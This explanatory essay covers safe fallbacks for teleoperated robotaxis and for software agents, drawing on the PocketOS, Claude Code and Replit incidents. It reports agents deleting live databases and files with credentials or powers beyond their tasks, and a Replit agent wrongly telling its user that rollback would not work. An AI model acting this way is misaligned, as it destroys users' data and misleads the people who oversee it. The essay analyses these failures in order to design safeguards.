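*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem et al., 2026) describes a car that reaches roadworks it was not designed to handle. A remote driver takes over, but the connection drops halfway through. The remote driver can no longer steer, and the car's own driving system is outside its operational design domain. Braking in a straight line is a poor fallback, and some of the same researchers had judged it unsafe in earlier simulations of an urban road.

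They propose allowing remote driving only if the car has a separate system, built solely for this purpose, that can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the remote driver. This resembles the F-16's rule that the main controller may act only while the backup could still make the aircraft safe. A company would no longer have to prove that the connection never fails, a proof that is almost impossible to give.

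But the separate system must interpret roadworks well enough to stop safely where the main driving system could not handle them. Brettin and colleagues demonstrate the concept with a worked example, not a car on the road. Their proposal also departs from the ISO standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, which treats the manoeuvre as a function of the driving system.

Driving a car remotely would also take staff longer than answering a confirmation request. If each car took three minutes to move, 40 people could clear only about 13 cars a minute, compared with 80 confirmation requests a minute.

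### Cars that respond to people nearby

When traffic lights are out, a human driver can follow a police officer's hand signals. A robotaxi that could do the same would need remote staff less often, and a firefighter could wave it out of the way. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds per decision.

Its developers tested it under controlled conditions, with a limited set of standard gestures. Smoke, bad weather or a passing lorry could make recognition much worse. Even at 97% accuracy, a fleet that passed 1,000 officers would misread about 30 of them. Tandon and colleagues therefore suggest that the car estimate its confidence in both its reading of the gesture and the person's authority to give it, and use both estimates to plan its path.

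Authority may be the harder of the two to judge. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. If the car obeys anyone, a prankster can send it into cross traffic, but if it obeys only people in a recognised uniform, it may ignore a bystander warning it about a crash.

Hogan also asks what happens if an officer directs a robotaxi onto a highway where it is not allowed to drive. Since 11 November, this could happen to a Waymo at any California freeway entrance. The car could stop and request instructions from remote staff, but if the officer is diverting a whole street, every robotaxi there may send the same request at once.

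## Software agents that must stop, ask or undo

A software agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running commands or editing files. Unlike a robotaxi, which waits for a person to answer when it is unsure about a dark junction, a software agent can often carry on without asking anyone. On 24 April 2026, one such agent ran into a minor obstacle and deleted a company's live database.

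The company, PocketOS, makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the data, published its side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It had a routine task in the *staging environment*, a test version of the system separate from *production*, the live one. Crane describes what followed:

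1. The agent found that a login credential did not match.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway.
3. To do so it needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It sent Railway a one-line command to delete the volume, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held production data. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups disappeared too.

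Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and did not know that it could also delete data.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. An explanation like this is a plausible reconstruction and may not match what produced the command. But it lists sensible checks, so the model could name them, and nothing required the model to do that before it acted.

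The agent also quoted a rule it had broken, which banned "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of files, and the rule doesn't mention storage volumes, so the agent had to apply it to an unlisted case.

More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway eventually recovered the whole database, as Tom's Hardware also reported. The damage was reversible, but PocketOS could not rely on that while people were arriving to collect their cars.

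| Safeguard | On 24 April | Railway's response |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the token | It had access to the whole account | Railway will make the choice of access clearer |
| Chance to undo | 48 hours for deletions on Railway's website, none for commands from programs | 48 hours for both |
| Backups | They vanished from the customer's view along with the volume | Railway now delays their deletion too |

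At least one other customer had already lost a volume, on 13 April, because there was no undo period. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained that the 48-hour undo period applied only to deletions made on the website.

Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers, while Abdelwahab replies that users can restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment. But these settings limit where a token works, not which operations it allows. A token for managing the live site's addresses would still need access to production, so even the narrowest setting might not have prevented the deletion.

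Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot give by itself, such as a reply to a text message. Railway instead extended the undo period, which helps even if nobody recognised the mistake at the time, but someone still has to notice it within 48 hours. If an agent deletes a little-used database at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the period ends before staff return on Monday.

### Why a software agent has no rating plate

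Unlike a lift's load, the difficulty of a software agent's task cannot be measured in advance. A task that looks simple may turn out to depend on an undocumented link between two systems.

The closest thing to a rating is the *time horizon*, which the independent evaluator METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, to show how long each one takes. METR then runs the AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%.

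*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure measures task difficulty, not how long a model can safely work alone. It also assumes that the model fails half the time, a much weaker standard than a lift's rated load.

A stricter standard gives a far shorter figure. If t is the human time and h the 50% horizon, a curve of the kind METR fits is

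chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks one-fifth as long. Then b is about 0.86, and the agent reaches 99% only on tasks of about 8 minutes.

That last figure is very uncertain. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, the time a human needs is a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed.

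Even an accurate average is a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed at a particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who knows the horizon still doesn't know which group a new task belongs to, and retrying won't help if the agent always fails that task.

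The PocketOS agent was probably well within its time horizon, since an engineer would presumably need only minutes to sort out a mismatched credential. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The danger was a single step with severe consequences, which the horizon did not cover. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's acknowledgement, in its original paper, that very few of its tasks are "punishing".

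Ordinary work also differs from METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that horizons there are much shorter than METR's. An operator should therefore not use METR's measurements as a rating for a different kind of work, although these findings do not make the measurements wrong.

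### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent can decide whether to ask in much the same way as the mine-clearing robot decides whether to stop. Let q be the chance that the action is wrong, L the time lost if it is, and c the time a question takes. If the person's answer is reliable, the agent should ask when

q > c / L.

The figures below are invented and assume that a question takes 5 minutes.

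| Action | Time lost if wrong | Ask if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file with a saved earlier version | 10 minutes | 50% |
| Deleting a database that staff can restore | 30 minutes | 17% |
| Deleting a database with no backup | 200 hours | 0.04% |

An agent that is 99% sure should therefore edit the file without asking, but should still ask before deleting a database with no backup. Adding an undo period moves the deletion from the bottom row to the middle row, which changes the right decision far more than slightly improving the agent's judgement would.

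The bottom row also shows why an agent's own confidence is not enough to justify an irreversible action. Testers would need to watch the agent make about 7,200 such decisions without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.04%. Requiring a person's approval every time is simpler.

Slow answers make asking less worthwhile, as they did for the robotaxis waiting in San Francisco. If a reply takes an hour, the agent should never ask about the file edit, but the limit for the irreversible deletion rises only to 0.5%.

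### A safer order of work

An agent that has to change a live system can combine several fallbacks:

1. It asks for clarification if the request has two readings that lead to different actions.
2. It declines if it lacks the access or information to do the task properly, and leaves the system as it was.
3. It works with permissions that cover only this task.
4. It saves a checkpoint, a record of the present state to which it can return, where it has no power to delete it.
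5. It tries the change on a copy and checks the result.
6. If the change cannot be undone, it shows a person exactly what it will do and waits for approval.
7. It makes the change, checks the live system and returns to the checkpoint if something is wrong.

The PocketOS agent could have stopped at the first or second step, because it had met a problem its instructions did not cover. The third step is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the agent's judgement. If the machine had held no usable token, the agent could not have deleted the volume even after guessing wrong.

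A copy protects the original only if the two are separate. In September 2026 a developer described on Reddit how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had deleted 48,218 live files after being told to work on copies and leave the originals alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the test copy contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the computer, in this case back to the live files.

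The agent found that the existing program could not refresh the copy in place, so it wrote its own clean-up script. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the script protected the junctions but not the folders nested below them. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which it was meant to delete only 7,332.

The same script destroyed the checkpoints. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of files, but their stored contents were gone. The developer had no up-to-date copy on another computer. The original post has disappeared, and the details come from one person's account, but the lesson is the same as at PocketOS, that an agent that can delete the original should not be able to delete the backup.

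Checkpoints are also useful only if people know they can use them. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database during a freeze on changes. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data, according to the engineer Jack Vanlightly. An agent that has just made an error may be wrong about how to repair it, so users should check the recovery options themselves.

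A rollback can also discard good work. According to Replit's description, quoted by The Stack, a rollback on its platform affects the whole development environment, including the user's own edits, database changes and the conversation with the agent. Frequent checkpoints reduce this loss. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollbacks and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

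### Why stopping halfway can do damage

Unlike a car that stops in its lane, a software agent that stops in the middle of a task may leave two systems with conflicting records.

An agent moving 10,000 subscribers to a new payment company might open a new subscription for each one and then cancel the old one. If someone stops the agent between those two steps, one customer pays twice. If the agent cancels first, a stop between the steps leaves one customer unbilled. In both cases, some customers are on the new system and the rest are on the old one, and staff need to know which are which.

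Within a single database, engineers can avoid this with a *transaction*, which groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. A transaction normally cannot cover another company's system, and it cannot recall an email. In those cases the agent has to compensate with a second action, such as a refund or a correction.

Restoring only one of two linked systems causes the same problem. When Crane loaded the three-month-old backup, newer customers were missing from PocketOS's database but were still in the records of Stripe, the payment company, which kept billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks.

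A software agent is in a safe state when all the records agree. It may have to do more work to reach one, just as a car may have to keep driving to reach the hard shoulder. A good design marks safe points in advance, records each completed step and makes steps safe to repeat, so that a restart does not charge anyone twice. The stop button can then halt the agent at the next safe point, while a separate control stops it immediately in an emergency, such as when a script is deleting the wrong files.

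### How often a coding agent asks

The largest set of measurements comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studied Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

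Anthropic used its own model to sort the reasons for 500,000 stops by the agent and 500,000 interruptions by people:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
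| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

At PocketOS, another company's agent running on an Anthropic model had two of these reasons to stop (a credential problem and a destructive action) but continued. Averages like these can show that agents often ask, but they don't show whether an agent will ask when it matters most.

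The model asks more questions on complex tasks, which is evidence that it responds to difficulty. This is weaker evidence that it recognises its own limits, because complex requests also contain more choices that only the user can make. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops.

An agent can err by asking a needless question (a false alarm) or by failing to ask a necessary one (a miss). Anthropic's figures do not give the rate of either error. People supplied context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. Some of these were probably misses, but in others the user may have thought of something that no agent could have known to ask. Researchers could measure both errors by removing a vital fact from some tasks, leaving others complete, and counting how often the agent asks in each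 group. A threshold for asking that suits one set of tasks may not suit another, as with the alarms on learned robots.

An agent's work can improve even as people intervene less. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Many of the earlier interventions may have become unnecessary as the model improved.

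The missing rate cannot be calculated from reports of serious damage either. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without any attacker, but that count means little without the number of tasks that agents completed safely. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection against such damage.

### Approval that people stop reading

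By default, Claude Code asks permission before it runs commands or edits files, according to AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

This looks like approval fatigue, in which people grow tired of prompts and stop reading them. Anthropic suggests a more reassuring explanation, that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. Their interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Both explanations can be true. People who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to reach 750 sessions.

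Having a person watch the agent works well when it is slowly going in the wrong direction, but poorly when the damage is fast or irreversible. At PocketOS, a single command did all the damage. The script that deleted the developer's files removed about 540 a second on average, so someone who took 10 seconds to notice and press stop would have lost over 5,000.

Requiring a person to approve every action doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asks only before irreversible actions would need approval for about eight in every 1,000. A person could review those eight in 8 minutes, at a minute each, whereas approving all 1,000 at 5 seconds each would take 83 minutes and leave hardly any time to read the prompts.

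Long tasks make blanket approval especially impractical. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks in that sample but 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because the model that classified the actions sometimes mislabeled ones without human involvement as having it. Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval for every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". This argument is good for edits that a user can reverse, but it does not extend to the eight irreversible actions.

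Someone still has to identify those eight correctly. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had expected its command to affect only staging, so it might well have labelled the deletion harmless. The hosting company is better placed to apply the label because its system holds the volume and can check what is stored there, whichever agent sends the command.
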